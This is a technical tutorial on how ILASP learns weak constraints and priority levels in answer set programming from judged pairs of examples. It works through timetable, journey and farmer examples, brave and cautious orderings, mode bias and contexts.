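# Learning Weak Constraints and Priority Orderings from Judged Pairs in ILASP

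## Answer set programs and how weak constraints rank their solutions

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) is a program that learns logical rules from examples. Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda developed it at Imperial College London. To teach it preferences, a user supplies pairs of situations and marks the better one in each pair, and ILASP searches for a short list of ranked penalties that orders each pair the same way. The practical question is whether a modest number of such judgments can become a written list of priorities that people can read and check. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, derived 210 labelled pairs of recipes for each of 54 people, trained neural networks on them, and used ILASP to express what the networks had learned as rules.

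The penalties that ILASP learns are called weak constraints, a feature of the logic programming language answer set programming (ASP). They make sense only in a program that has several solutions to choose from.

### Answer sets

In answer set programming the programmer describes a problem by rules and leaves the search for solutions to a solver such as clingo. The running example of Law, Russo and Broda (2015), in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*, is an academic's timetable for interviewing undergraduates. Its smallest version has two days with two slots each:

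```
slot(m,1).  slot(m,2).  slot(t,1).  slot(t,2).
0 { assign(D,S) } 1 :- slot(D,S).
```

The four facts in the first line define slots 1 and 2 on both Monday and Tuesday. The second line is a choice rule. The sign `:-` means "if"; the part before it is the head of the rule and the part after it is the body. Capital letters are variables, which the solver replaces with every value that fits, so the line stands for four rules, one per slot. Each rule lets the solver either place an interview in that slot or leave it empty. These four choices give sixteen possible timetables. Each timetable is an answer set, which is a set of true statements that forms one solution of the program.

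An answer set must satisfy every rule and contain only what the rules support. Whether a conclusion is supported can depend on the word "not", which in this language means "nothing in the program derives it". *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) gives the example `cycle :- not rain.` With no other information, the program has one answer set, which contains `cycle`. If the fact `rain` is added, the answer set no longer contains `cycle`.

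To test whether a candidate set is an answer set, we delete every rule whose body negates something in the candidate, remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, and find the smallest set of statements that satisfies what is left. The candidate is an answer set exactly when it equals this smallest set. For example, suppose the program contains the fact `rain` and the candidate is {rain, cycle}. The cycling rule negates `rain`, which is in the candidate, so we delete that rule. The smallest set is then {rain}, and the candidate fails. For a choice rule, the test keeps exactly the optional statements that the candidate contains, which is why every selection of interview slots supports itself.

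### Hard and weak constraints

A hard constraint is a rule with an empty head, and it removes answer sets. Law and colleagues use this one:

```
:- busy(D,S), assign(D,S).
```

No answer set may contain an interview in a slot where the academic is busy. If the program also contains the fact `busy(m,1)`, this constraint rules out eight of the sixteen timetables.

A weak constraint removes nothing. It charges a cost to the answer sets that match its conditions, and the costs put the answer sets in order. Calimeri, Faber and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format*, set out the standard form:

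```
:~ b1, ..., bn. [w@l, t1, ..., tm]
```

The sign `:~` marks the rule as a weak constraint. The body, b1 to bn, lists the conditions under which the constraint applies. The bracket, or tail, begins with the weight w, the penalty for one match. The weight can be a fixed number or a variable that takes its value from the body, so a constraint can add one penalty point per bus or per metre walked. A negative weight is a reward. The priority level l, an integer, follows the @. Higher levels are more important, and a constraint with no stated level has level 0. The terms t1 to tm determine which matches count as separate.

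The ASP Competition has used this standard since 2013, and *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026), which describes a recent solver, still follows its syntax for weak constraints. The weak constraints that ILASP returns are therefore already program code, which a solver can apply to new cases without translation.

### Costs and terms

To find the cost of an answer set, the solver first collects the tails of all the weak constraints whose bodies the answer set satisfies, with values in place of the variables. It collects them as a set, so identical tails count once. The cost at a level is then the sum of the weights in the tails at that level:

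cost(A, l) = Σ w, over all distinct tuples (w, l, t1, …, tm) that A matches

The word "distinct" does a lot of work here. Law and colleagues illustrate it with three weak constraints for the four-slot timetable that differ only in their terms:

```
W1   :~ assign(D,S). [1@1]
W2   :~ assign(D,S). [1@1, D]
W3   :~ assign(D,S). [1@1, D, S]
```

Suppose the academic interviews in both Monday slots, so the body matches twice. Under W1 both matches yield the same tail, (1, 1), so the timetable's penalty is 1. Under W2 both yield (1, 1, m), and the penalty is also 1. Under W3 the tails are (1, 1, m, 1) and (1, 1, m, 2), so the penalty is 2. If the second interview moves to Tuesday, W2 yields one tail for each day and its penalty rises to 2, while the penalties under W1 and W3 don't change.

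| Timetable | Cost under W1 | Cost under W2 | Cost under W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interviews | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monday 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Monday 1, Tuesday 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All four slots | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The three constraints differ only in their terms. All three rank the empty timetable first, since nothing in the program requires an interview, but they rank the other fifteen differently. W1 ranks them all equally. W2 counts the days in use, so the six timetables confined to one day beat the nine that spread over two. W3 counts interviews, so timetables with fewer interviews rank higher. An academic who holds W1 dislikes having any interviews, one who holds W2 dislikes coming in on an extra day, and one who holds W3 dislikes each interview.

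Identical tails also merge across constraints, because a tail does not identify the rule that produced it. Two unrelated weak constraints that both end in `[1@1]` add a total penalty of only 1 when both match. Anyone writing weak constraints by hand has to watch for this. ILASP has less room for this mistake, because the 2015 paper's definition of what it may learn makes the terms in the tail the same as the terms of the body. A learned penalty on `assign(D,S)` therefore has the form of W3.

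### Comparing answer sets across levels

With several priority levels an answer set has several costs, and the comparison starts from the top. Answer set A beats answer set B if there is a level l such that

cost(A, l) < cost(B, l), and cost(A, k) = cost(B, k) for every level k above l.

The highest priority level at which two answer sets differ determines which is better, regardless of the levels below it. The better one "dominates" the other. An answer set is optimal if no other dominates it, and a program may have several optimal answer sets.

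Law, Russo and Broda (2016), in *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples*, introduced an example about journeys through a city that shows three levels at work. Law and Russo, in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, a set of tutorial slides, use a close variant with three weak constraints. The one at level 3 charges a point for each leg on which the traveller walks through an area with a crime rating over 4. The one at level 2 charges a point for each bus. The one at level 1 charges the length of each leg on foot, so its weight is a variable, D:

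```
:~ mode(L,walk), distance(L,D). [D@1, L]
```

The traveller wants above all to avoid dangerous walks, then to take few buses, then to walk a short distance. The slides compare four journeys:

| Journey | Level 3 (dangerous walks) | Level 2 (buses) | Level 1 (metres walked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: walk 400 m in a safe area, then one bus | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| B: one bus, then walk 1 km in an area rated 5 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
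| C: two buses | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D: one bus, then walk 2 km in a safe area | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |

From best to worst, the order is A, D, C, B. Journey B ranks last because it is worse than all the others at level 3. Journey C ranks below D, even though C involves no walking and D involves two kilometres, because C needs a second bus and buses have higher priority than distance. Only A and D tie on the two upper levels, so theirs is the only comparison decided by walking distance.

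No reduction in cost at a lower level makes up for an increase at a higher one. Whether very large weights on a single level could imitate this depends on how large the lower-level costs can get. The 2015 paper contains an example. Its larger timetable has three days of three slots, and each slot belongs to course c1 or c2. The academic's first priority, at level 2, is to avoid c1 interviews. The second, at level 1, is to avoid several interviews on one day, and its constraint adds one point for every ordered pair of interviews on the same day, which makes 2 points for a day with two interviews and 6 for a day with three. One timetable has seven interviews, all for c2, and a cost of 0 at level 2 and 10 at level 1. Another has three interviews, one of them for c1, and a cost of 1 at level 2 and 2 at level 1. The timetable with seven interviews is preferred because its cost at level 2 is lower.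 An academic who finds this absurd has to reject the list of priorities, and can trace the problem to one line of it.

The order of the levels is easy to reverse by mistake. In one passage, Fossemò and colleagues describe level 1 as minimised first, although their paper's general definition follows the standard and starts from the highest level. Their example program offers three optional items. Item a costs 1 at level 2, item b costs 3 at level 1, and item c costs −1 at level 2, which makes it a reward. Choosing c alone is best under either order, so the optimum does not reveal the mistake. But taking b and c together costs −1 at level 2 and 3 at level 1, while taking nothing costs 0 at both, so b and c together rank above taking nothing under the standard rule and below it if level 1 is minimised first.

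### Learning such rules from examples

So far a person has written the rules. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that tries to find them from examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe what sets it apart: most machine learning represents data as tables and learns functions, whereas ILP works with logic programs and learns relations. An ILP system starts with background knowledge (rules and facts that the user already accepts), a set of examples, and a hypothesis space, which is the stock of rules it may use. It looks for a hypothesis, a set of rules from that stock, that accounts for the examples when joined to the background knowledge. Many systems, ILASP among them, look for the shortest one. D'Asaro's cycling rule is the result of a very small task of this kind. There are two examples, a dry day on which the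 speaker cycles and a rainy day on which the speaker does not, and the learner returns `cycle :- not rain.`

D'Asaro ran that task on FastLAS, a faster relative of ILASP. FastLAS cannot take weak constraints as input or learn them, so work on preferences still uses ILASP.

Before 2015, ILP researchers had tried to learn preferences with systems such as TILDE and Aleph. According to Law and colleagues, this work learned ratings, which sort objects into classes like good, poor and bad. They object that ratings do not identify a best solution, since some good objects may be better than others. Learning to rank instead uses comparisons between pairs of objects to learn a rule that can compare any two. Researchers usually did this with neural networks and similar tools, whose workings people cannot easily interpret. Weak constraints suit the task because they order every answer set of a program,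 including those nobody has compared.

Ranking requires more questions. Fossemò and colleagues note that a complete ordering of k items breaks down into k(k−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. For their 100 recipes, that would be 4,950 comparisons per person, and they had 210. The learner therefore has to generalise from a small fraction of the possible pairs, and a short list of penalties is one hypothesis about how a person's judgments extend to the rest.

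Law, Russo and Broda published the first version of ILASP in 2014, for programs without weak constraints. The 2015 paper added weak constraints and a new algorithm, ILASP2. The 2016 paper let each example carry its own facts, such as the legs of one journey, and sped up the search when there are many examples. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) dealt with examples that may be wrong. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) surveys the whole series, and *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) is the main later paper. Other researchers still use ILASP as a component. For example, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses it to learn reward machines, small automata that describe a task to a learning agent.

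The 2014 version of ILASP could not learn preferences, however many examples it was given. Its examples specified only which answer sets a program should or should not have, and weak constraints do not affect that. Removing a weak constraint from a hypothesis shortens it without changing its answer sets, so a learner that looks for the shortest hypothesis would never keep one. The 2015 paper therefore introduced the ordering example, a pair of described situations with a comparison between them. A brave ordering example requires at least one matching pair of answer sets to follow the stated order, and a cautious one requires every matching pair to follow it.

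## How a judged pair becomes an ordering example

ILASP's ordinary examples describe one situation at a time. A positive example describes a situation that must be possible, so at least one answer set of the learned program must match it, while a negative example describes one that no answer set may match. According to the ILASP documentation page *Specifying a Learning Task*, these examples suffice to teach any program made of normal rules, choice rules and hard constraints, up to strong equivalence. (Two programs are strongly equivalent if they have the same answer sets no matter what rules one adds to both.) They can never teach a weak constraint, because deleting one shortens the hypothesis without changing its answer sets.

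These examples can express a prohibition but not a preference. D'Asaro describes a farmer choosing among a cat, a dog and a fish. The farmer wants as many animals as possible but would rather they did not eat one another. Dogs eat cats and cats eat fish. FastLAS has no ordering examples, and it can learn the conflict only as a hard rule, which forbids owning the cat with the fish instead of ranking that choice lower.

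### Partial interpretations

People rarely describe a situation completely, so ILASP's examples may leave things open. Law and colleagues define a partial interpretation e as a pair of sets of statements, the inclusions and the exclusions. An answer set A extends e if it contains every inclusion and no exclusion:

e^inc ⊆ A and e^exc ∩ A = ∅

Statements in neither set may be true or false. The 2015 paper gives two partial interpretations for the timetable with two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday:

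- e1 has the inclusions assign(m,1) and assign(m,2), and the exclusions assign(t,1) and assign(t,2).
- e2 has the inclusions assign(m,1) and assign(t,1), and no exclusions.

The description e1 fixes all four slots, so only one of the sixteen timetables extends it, the one with both Monday slots filled and Tuesday free. e2 leaves the second slot on each day open, so four timetables extend it. An academic who says "I would rather do two interviews on Monday than come in on both days" is likewise comparing one timetable with several.

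### Brave and cautious respect

An ordering example is a pair of partial interpretations ⟨e1, e2⟩, where e1 describes the better situation. Since several answer sets may extend each description, the definition has to settle which of them the judgment is about. Law and colleagues offer two readings:

- A program bravely respects ⟨e1, e2⟩ if there is at least one pair of answer sets A1 and A2 such that A1 extends e1, A2 extends e2, and A1 beats A2.
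- A program cautiously respects ⟨e1, e2⟩ if A1 beats A2 for every such pair.

As with weak constraints in general, one answer set beats another if it has a lower cost at the highest level where their costs differ, so a tie does not count. Testing the pair ⟨e1, e2⟩ on three weak constraints shows how the readings differ. W1 penalises having any interviews, W2 penalises each day in use, and W3 penalises each interview.

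| Timetable | Extends | Cost under W1 | Cost under W2 | Cost under W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 and 2 | e1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Monday 1, Tuesday 1 | e2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Monday 1 and 2, Tuesday 1 | e2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Monday 1, Tuesday 1 and 2 | e2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All four slots | e2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Under W1 every timetable in the table has the same cost, so the program respects the judgment neither bravely nor cautiously. Under W2 the Monday timetable has cost 1 and all four alternatives have cost 2, so the program respects it both bravely and cautiously. Under W3 the Monday timetable has a lower cost than three of the alternatives but the same cost as the one with one interview on each day, so the program respects the judgment bravely but not cautiously.

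A learner could accept either W2 or W3 if it received this pair as a brave ordering, but it would have to reject W3 if the ordering were cautious. A cautious ordering gives the learner more information, but the person must be willing to stand by the comparison in every case that fits the descriptions.

Some judged pairs make sense only as brave orderings. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, the ILASP user manual (Law, Russo and Broda, 2017), turns the farmer's problem into a learning task whose best option is to own the dog and the fish without the cat. One of its orderings ranks this option above "a fish but no cat", which fits both the fish alone and the best option itself. A cautious ordering would require the best option to beat itself, which no set of weak constraints can achieve, so the manual uses a brave one. Another ordering ranks the best option above "a dog but no fish",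 which fits the dog alone and the dog with the cat. This ordering is cautious because the best option should beat both. From four such orderings, ILASP learned two weak constraints. The one at level 2 penalises owning two animals of which one eats the other, and the one at level 1 rewards each animal owned.

### The learning task

Law and colleagues call the whole problem Learning from Ordered Answer Sets. A task has six parts:

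T = ⟨B, S_M, E⁺, E⁻, O^b, O^c⟩

B is the background knowledge and S_M the hypothesis space. E⁺ and E⁻ are the positive and negative examples, each of them a partial interpretation. O^b and O^c are the brave and cautious orderings. A hypothesis H solves the task if it meets five conditions:

1. Every rule in H comes from S_M.
2. For every positive example, at least one answer set of B ∪ H extends it.
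3. No answer set of B ∪ H extends a negative example.
4. B ∪ H bravely respects every ordering in O^b.
5. B ∪ H cautiously respects every ordering in O^c.

An optimal solution is one with the fewest literals, counting only the literals in a weak constraint's body and not its weight or level. ILASP also accepts examples that a hypothesis may fail to cover in return for a penalty. The optimal solution is then the one with the lowest score, which is its length plus the penalties for the examples it doesn't cover.

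Both descriptions in an ordering must also appear among the positive examples, because Law and colleagues saw no reason to ask for an order between situations that no answer set matches. Each positive example needs at least one matching answer set, so any program that respects an ordering cautiously also respects it bravely. Without this requirement, a learner could satisfy the user's judgment cautiously by ruling out every answer set that extends one of the descriptions, since no pair would be left to violate the ordering.

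The 2015 paper has a small task that uses most of these parts. The background is the four-slot timetable, plus the fact that the academic is busy in the first Monday slot. One positive example has both Tuesday slots filled and the second Monday slot empty. The other has the second Monday slot and the first Tuesday slot filled. The negative example is any interview in the first Monday slot. One cautious ordering ranks the Tuesday-only example above the one that covers both days.

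The empty hypothesis fails because some answer sets put an interview in the busy slot. It also fails the ordering example, because all answer sets tie without weak constraints. Adding the hard constraint `:- busy(D,S), assign(D,S).` satisfies the negative example but leaves the tie. Adding W2 as well breaks the tie, because the Tuesday-only timetable then has a penalty of 1, while the two timetables that extend the other description have a penalty of 2 each. The hard constraint and W2 together therefore solve the task.

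A second task in the paper shows how much one cautious judgment can cover. Its timetable has nine slots over three days, and the target is the academic who wants above all to avoid interviews for course c1, and then to avoid several interviews on one day. Only the first Monday slot and the second Wednesday slot belong to c1. Three orderings go into the task:

| Reading | Better description | Worse description | Pairs of timetables |
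|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | At most Monday 1, Tuesday 2 and Wednesday 3 in use | Monday 1 and 2 both in use | 8 × 128 = 1,024 |
| Cautious | Monday 1, Tuesday 2, Wednesday 1 and 2 all free | All of Tuesday in use | 32 × 64 = 2,048 |
| Brave | Seven given slots in use, all for c2 | Exactly Monday 1, Wednesday 1 and 3 in use | 4 × 1 = 4 |

In the top row, a timetable on the better side has at most one c1 interview and no two interviews on the same day. A timetable on the worse side has at least one c1 interview and two interviews on Monday. The better timetable therefore has the lower penalty at level 2 or, if the two tie there, at level 1. In the middle row, a timetable on the better side has no c1 interview and a penalty of at most 4 at level 1, while a full Tuesday alone adds a penalty of 6.

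The ordering in the bottom row holds for only one of its four pairs. The description of the preferred timetable names seven c2 slots but does not rule out the two c1 slots. If both c1 slots are empty, the timetable has a penalty of 0 at level 2 and beats the alternative, which has a penalty of 1. If one is in use, the two timetables tie at level 2, and the fuller one loses at level 1 by 14 to 2. If both are in use, it loses at level 2. The intended priorities would therefore have violated this judgment if the user had entered it as a cautious ordering. The user would have to add the two c1 slots to the exclusions to make the cautious reading safe. Accidentally leaving something out of a description can thus make a true judgment unusable.

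### The mode bias

The hypothesis space comes from the mode bias, a set of declarations that the user writes before learning starts. For weak constraints the mode bias has to settle three things: which conditions may appear in a body, which weights a constraint may charge, and how many priority levels there may be. The 2017 manual uses these declarations for a version of the interview problem:

| Declaration | What it allows |
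|---|---|
| `#modeo(assigned(var(day), var(time)), (positive)).` | The condition that a slot has an interview |
| `#modeo(1, type(var(day), var(time), const(course)), (positive)).` | The condition that a slot belongs to a named course, at most once in a rule |
| `#modeo(1, var(day) != var(day)).` | The condition that two days differ, at most once in a rule |
| `#constant(course, c2).` | c2 as a course name |
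| `#weight(1).` | A penalty of one point and no other weight |
| `#maxv(4).` | Up to four variables in a rule |
| `#maxp(2).` | Priority levels 1 and 2 |

The placeholder `var(day)` stands for a variable over days, and `const(course)` stands for one of the course names the user lists with `#constant`. A number at the front, which ILASP's *Mode Declarations* calls the recall, limits how often a rule may use the condition. The option `positive` excludes the condition's "not" form.

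ILASP generates 64 candidate weak constraints from these seven lines, combining 32 different bodies with two priority levels. A hypothesis can be any subset of these candidates, but by default ILASP searches only hypotheses with a total size of at most 15.

The user can let a constraint take its weight from the situation by naming a type of variable in `#weight` instead of a number. In an example by Fossemò and colleagues, items have a numerical value, and the allowed weights are 1, −1, the value and its negative. The single condition "the item has value V" then yields eight candidate constraints, because each of the four weights can be used at either of two priority levels.

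The person who writes the mode bias decides in advance which preferences ILASP can learn. In the interview declarations, c2 is the only course and 1 the only weight that ILASP can use. No candidate constraint can therefore penalise c1 interviews specifically, and none can reward c2 interviews, because there are no negative weights. If the academic dislikes c1, more judgments would not help. The user would have to notice the omission and add a line to the mode bias.

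ILASP also fixes the terms in the tail, with less obvious consequences. In the 2017 version, every constraint that ILASP generates carries all the terms of its body plus one number unique to the rule. The number ensures that two learned constraints never merge their costs by accident. But W2, which charges once per day in use, needs a tail that contains the day without the slot, so ILASP does not generate it. (The small task above could use W2 because its authors left the hypothesis space unrestricted.) In the manual's interview task, ILASP learned a substitute:

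```
:~ assigned(V0, V1), assigned(V2, V3), V0 != V2. [1@1, 2, V0, V1, V2, V3]
```

The learned constraint adds a penalty of 1 for every ordered pair of interviews on different days. Like W2, it ranks one busy day above two days with an interview each, but the two constraints can rank other timetables differently. W2 gives a penalty of 3 to a timetable with one interview on each of three days and 2 to a timetable with three interviews on each of two days, so it ranks the two-day timetable higher. The learned constraint gives them penalties of 6 and 18, so it ranks the three-day timetable higher. A user who wants W2 can write out the hypothesis space by hand, with any tails they like.

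### Contexts

Timetables share one set of slots, so the background knowledge can describe them all, but each journey has its own legs and distances, and nobody can list every possible journey in advance. Law and colleagues therefore let each example have its own context, a small program that applies only to that example. An example is then a pair ⟨e, C⟩ of a partial interpretation e and a context C, and an ordering example compares two of these pairs. To test whether a program P respects the ordering ⟨⟨e1, C1⟩, ⟨e2, C2⟩⟩, we take the answer sets of P ∪ C1 that extend e1 and the answer sets of P ∪ C2 that extend e2, and compare them under the weak constraints in P.

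The 2016 paper illustrates this with two coins. P lets each coin land on heads or tails and adds a penalty of 1 for each tail. C1 forces the coins to match, so its answer sets are two heads, with penalty 0, and two tails, with penalty 2. C2 forces them to differ, so both of its answer sets have penalty 1. P bravely respects the ordering that ranks C1 above C2, because two heads have a lower penalty than one head and one tail. P does not cautiously respect this ordering, because two tails have a higher penalty than one head and one tail.

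Contexts can't simply be added to the background knowledge, because the background applies to every example. Suppose someone goes out on one day and stays in on another, when it rains. If the rain were in the background, the two days would be identical, and no hypothesis could explain why the person went out on only one of them. Law and colleagues proved that any task with contexts has an equivalent without them. The translation adds a marker statement to every rule of a context, and a choice rule selects exactly one marker in each answer set. Contexts therefore add no new kinds of task, but they make tasks easier to write, and ILASP can search faster by using the information about which facts belong to which example.

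A context may contain facts, rules and hard constraints but no weak constraints, because if two contexts had different weak constraints, it would be unclear which set should decide the comparison. A context can therefore change the facts of a case but not the priorities. If a traveller minds walking only when it rains, a learned weak constraint has to include rain as a condition, and the mode bias has to allow that condition.

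### Comparison operators

Ordering examples could originally express only that one situation is strictly better than another. In the current version, they take an operator as their last argument, one of `<`, `>`, `<=`, `>=`, `=` and `!=`. The operators compare costs, so `<` means that the situation named first is better.

The direction of the preference is easy to get backwards. Fossemò and colleagues warn in a footnote that `>` in ILASP means the second item is preferred, whereas ≻ in the preference-learning literature means the first is. Their own example makes this kind of mistake. They rank the item with value 3 below the items with values 1 and 2, but explain the learned constraint as meaning that higher values are better.

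ILASP gained the operator `=` in 2016 because, when trained only on strict preferences, it was often wrong about ties. Law and colleagues had simulated travellers who were indifferent between some journeys, and the learned constraints frequently ranked one of these journeys above another. Two answer sets tie only if they have the same cost at every level, since the highest level at which they differ decides the comparison. An equality judgment therefore restricts every level of a hypothesis, while a strict preference requires only that the highest level with a difference favours the preferred answer set.

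### Four journeys

The documentation's main example, in ILASP's *Ordering Examples*, puts contexts and operators together. It resembles the journeys in the previous section, with other distances. Journey a looks like this:

```
#pos(eg_a, {}, {}, {
  leg_mode(1, walk).        leg_mode(2, bus).
  leg_distance(1, 500).     leg_distance(2, 3000).
  leg_crime_rating(1, 2).   leg_crime_rating(2, 4).
}).
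```

The parts are a name, the inclusions, the exclusions and the context. The inclusions and exclusions are empty because the context already describes the journey in full. Two judgments follow:

```
#brave_ordering(eg_a, eg_b, <).
#brave_ordering(eg_c, eg_d, =).
```

The traveller prefers a to b and is indifferent between c and d. With several more orderings of this kind, ILASP learns three weak constraints with the same priorities as those in the previous section: dangerous walks at level 3, buses at level 2 and walking distance at level 1. This time an area counts as dangerous if its crime rating is above 3. To check the two judgments, we work out the costs:

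| Journey | Leg 1 | Leg 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Walk 500 m, rating 2 | Bus 3,000 m, rating 4 | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| b | Bus 4,000 m, rating 2 | Walk 1,000 m, rating 5 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| c | Bus 400 m, rating 2 | Bus 3,000 m, rating 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| d | Bus 2,000 m, rating 5 | Bus 2,000 m, rating 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Journey a beats b at level 3 because only b includes a walk through a dangerous area. Journeys c and d have the same cost at every level, so they tie as required. Journey d passes through an area with a rating of 5, but by bus, and the level 3 constraint applies only to walking. The constraints also rank pairs that the two judgments do not cover. For instance, they put a above c because c needs a second bus.

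ILASP would not learn this list from the two judgments alone. The walking-distance constraint reproduces both by itself, since a involves 500 metres on foot and b involves 1,000, while c and d involve none. Learning the other two levels requires further comparisons.

### When there is only one answer set

The documentation uses brave orderings for the journeys, but cautious ones would give the same result. The background knowledge is empty, each context is a list of facts, and ILASP may add only weak constraints, which do not create or remove answer sets. Each journey therefore has exactly one answer set, so each judgment concerns exactly one pair of answer sets, and an ordering that holds for at least one pair holds for every pair.

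Most human comparisons have this form, because people usually choose between two concrete options. In their journey experiments, Law and colleagues used only brave orderings and no negative examples, since a negative example would have described an invalid journey. Fossemò and colleagues also encoded recipe comparisons as brave orderings. In such tasks the user does not have to choose a reading for each judgment.

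A context that consists only of facts cannot express that a value is unknown. Suppose nobody recorded the crime rating for the walk in journey a. The solver then finds no rating above 3 and adds no penalty at level 3, as if the area were safe. To express that the rating is unknown, the user has to add to the context a choice rule that selects one rating from 0 to 5. Journey a then has six answer sets, so the brave and cautious readings can differ again. The traveller's preference for a over b holds for all six, because even if both walks are dangerous, a ties with b on buses and involves less walking. A preference for a over c would hold only for the ratings from 0 to 3, so the learned constraints would respect it bravely but not cautiously.

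## What kinds of preference weak constraints can express

ILASP learns weak constraints from a few judged journeys, and these constraints rank every journey the facts can describe. The ranking compares any two journeys and has no cycles. Both properties follow from how a solver compares penalties, and they limit the preferences that weak constraints can represent.

### A complete ranking with ties

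If a program has finitely many priority levels, its weak constraints give a complete ranking of its answer sets. Each answer set has an integer cost at every level, even when infinitely many non-zero weights would enter the sum, since the standard by Calimeri and colleagues sets the cost to 0 in that case. Two answer sets tie if their costs are the same at every level. Otherwise, the highest level at which their costs differ determines which is preferred.

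The preference relation is also transitive. Suppose A beats B at level l and B beats C at level m, and let n be the higher of l and m. Above level n, all three have the same costs. At level n, A costs no more than B and B costs no more than C, and at least one of these inequalities is strict. A therefore costs less than C at level n and beats it. An answer set that ties with A has the same cost as A at every level, so it beats everything that A beats.

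The answer sets thus fall into tiers, with ties inside each tier. Conversely, weak constraints can produce any ranking of finitely many options into tiers, using one constraint per option, with a body that describes the option completely and a weight equal to its tier number. Such a list would explain nothing, so in practice the mode bias and the preference for short hypotheses allow far fewer rankings. No mode bias allows a cycle of strict preferences among fully described options, and a later section covers judgments that contain one.

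### Trade-offs, exceptions and changing priorities

Different levels express strict priority, and weights on the same level express a rate of exchange. The traveller from the earlier sections put buses at level 2 and walking distance at level 1. Another traveller might accept one more bus to save more than 500 metres on foot:

```
:~ leg_mode(L, bus). [500@1, L]
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D). [D@1, L, D]
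```

Journey C has two buses and no walking, while journey D has one bus and a two-kilometre walk. If taking fewer buses has strict priority, D is preferred. Under the exchange rate, C has a penalty of 1,000 points and D has a penalty of 2,500, so C is preferred.

The conditions in a weak constraint's body can also make penalties depend on combinations. The academic's constraint penalizes each pair of interviews on the same day, so each further interview on a day adds a larger penalty than the last.

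Adding "not" to a body creates an exception. The following traveller dislikes buses except in the rain:

```
:~ leg_mode(L, bus), not raining. [1@2, L]
```

The penalty applies unless the context contains `raining`, so it also applies when nobody recorded the weather. The choice between a positive and a negative condition therefore matters in cases that the examples do not cover. In the interview task by Law and colleagues, one optimal hypothesis penalises interviews for course c1, and another penalises interviews that are not for course c2. The two are equivalent as long as every slot belongs to c1 or c2. If the department added a third course, only the constraint with "not" would penalise its interviews.

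Conditions can also move a criterion to another level. Suppose a traveller cares more about avoiding dangerous areas than about avoiding buses at night, but less during the day:

```
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_crime_rating(L, C), C > 3, night. [1@3, L, C]
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_crime_rating(L, C), C > 3, not night. [1@1, L, C]
:~ leg_mode(L, bus). [1@2, L]
```

| Journey | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
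|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through a dangerous area by day | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One bus, by day or at night | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Walk through a dangerous area at night | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The constraints rank walking above taking the bus by day and below it at night. They also rank a walk by day above a bus ride at night, a comparison the traveller may never have considered.

In the ASP standard, a weak constraint's level is a term, like its weight, so it can be a variable. Someone writing the rules by hand could merge the two constraints on dangerous walks into one that ends in `[1@P, L, C]` and takes P from the context. But the 2015 definition of ILASP's hypothesis space gives each candidate constraint a fixed integer as its level, so ILASP has to learn one constraint for the night and another for the day.

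### Levels rewritten as weights

If costs have an upper limit, weights on a single level can reproduce any list of priorities. Suppose that the cost at every level is an integer from 0 to K. Multiply the cost at level l by (K+1)^l and add up the results:

S(A) = Σ cost(A, l) · (K+1)^l

The answer set with the lower total S is then always the one that wins level by level. To see why, let l be the highest level at which A and B differ, and let A have the lower cost there. This gives A an advantage of at least (K+1)^l. B's advantage on the lower levels is at most K points per level, which comes to

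K · ((K+1)^(l−1) + … + (K+1) + 1) = (K+1)^l − 1

if the levels start at 0, and less if they start at 1. A's advantage is therefore larger by at least one point. Decimal numbers work the same way: with K = 9, the costs are the digits, and a difference in the hundreds outweighs any difference in the tens and units. If rewards make some costs negative, K is the gap between the lowest and the highest cost a level can have.

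When the limits differ between levels, smaller weights are enough. None of the traveller's four journeys has more than 2,000 metres on foot or more than two buses. A bus can therefore cost 2,001 points and a dangerous walk 3 × 2,001 = 6,003:

| Journey | Dangerous walks | Buses | Metres walked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 400 | 2,401 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 4,001 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4,002 |
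| B | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 9,004 |

The order is A, D, C, B, the same as under the three levels, and D is ahead of C by one point. A journey with one bus and a walk of 2,500 metres in a safe area would have a total of 4,501, so it would rank below C. Under the three levels it would rank above C because it needs fewer buses. Strict priority and a steep trade-off give different orders only if a cost can exceed the limit used to set the weights.

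Some solvers have defined levels this way. *The DLV System for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, which describes an early solver with weak constraints, sets the multiplier for level 1 to 1. Each further multiplier is the previous one times the number of weak constraints times the largest weight, plus 1. The paper's example has three constraints and a largest weight of 4, so each point of weight at level 2 counts as 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The three answer sets have totals of 3, 4 and 13. The one with 13 breaks only a constraint of weight 1 at level 2.

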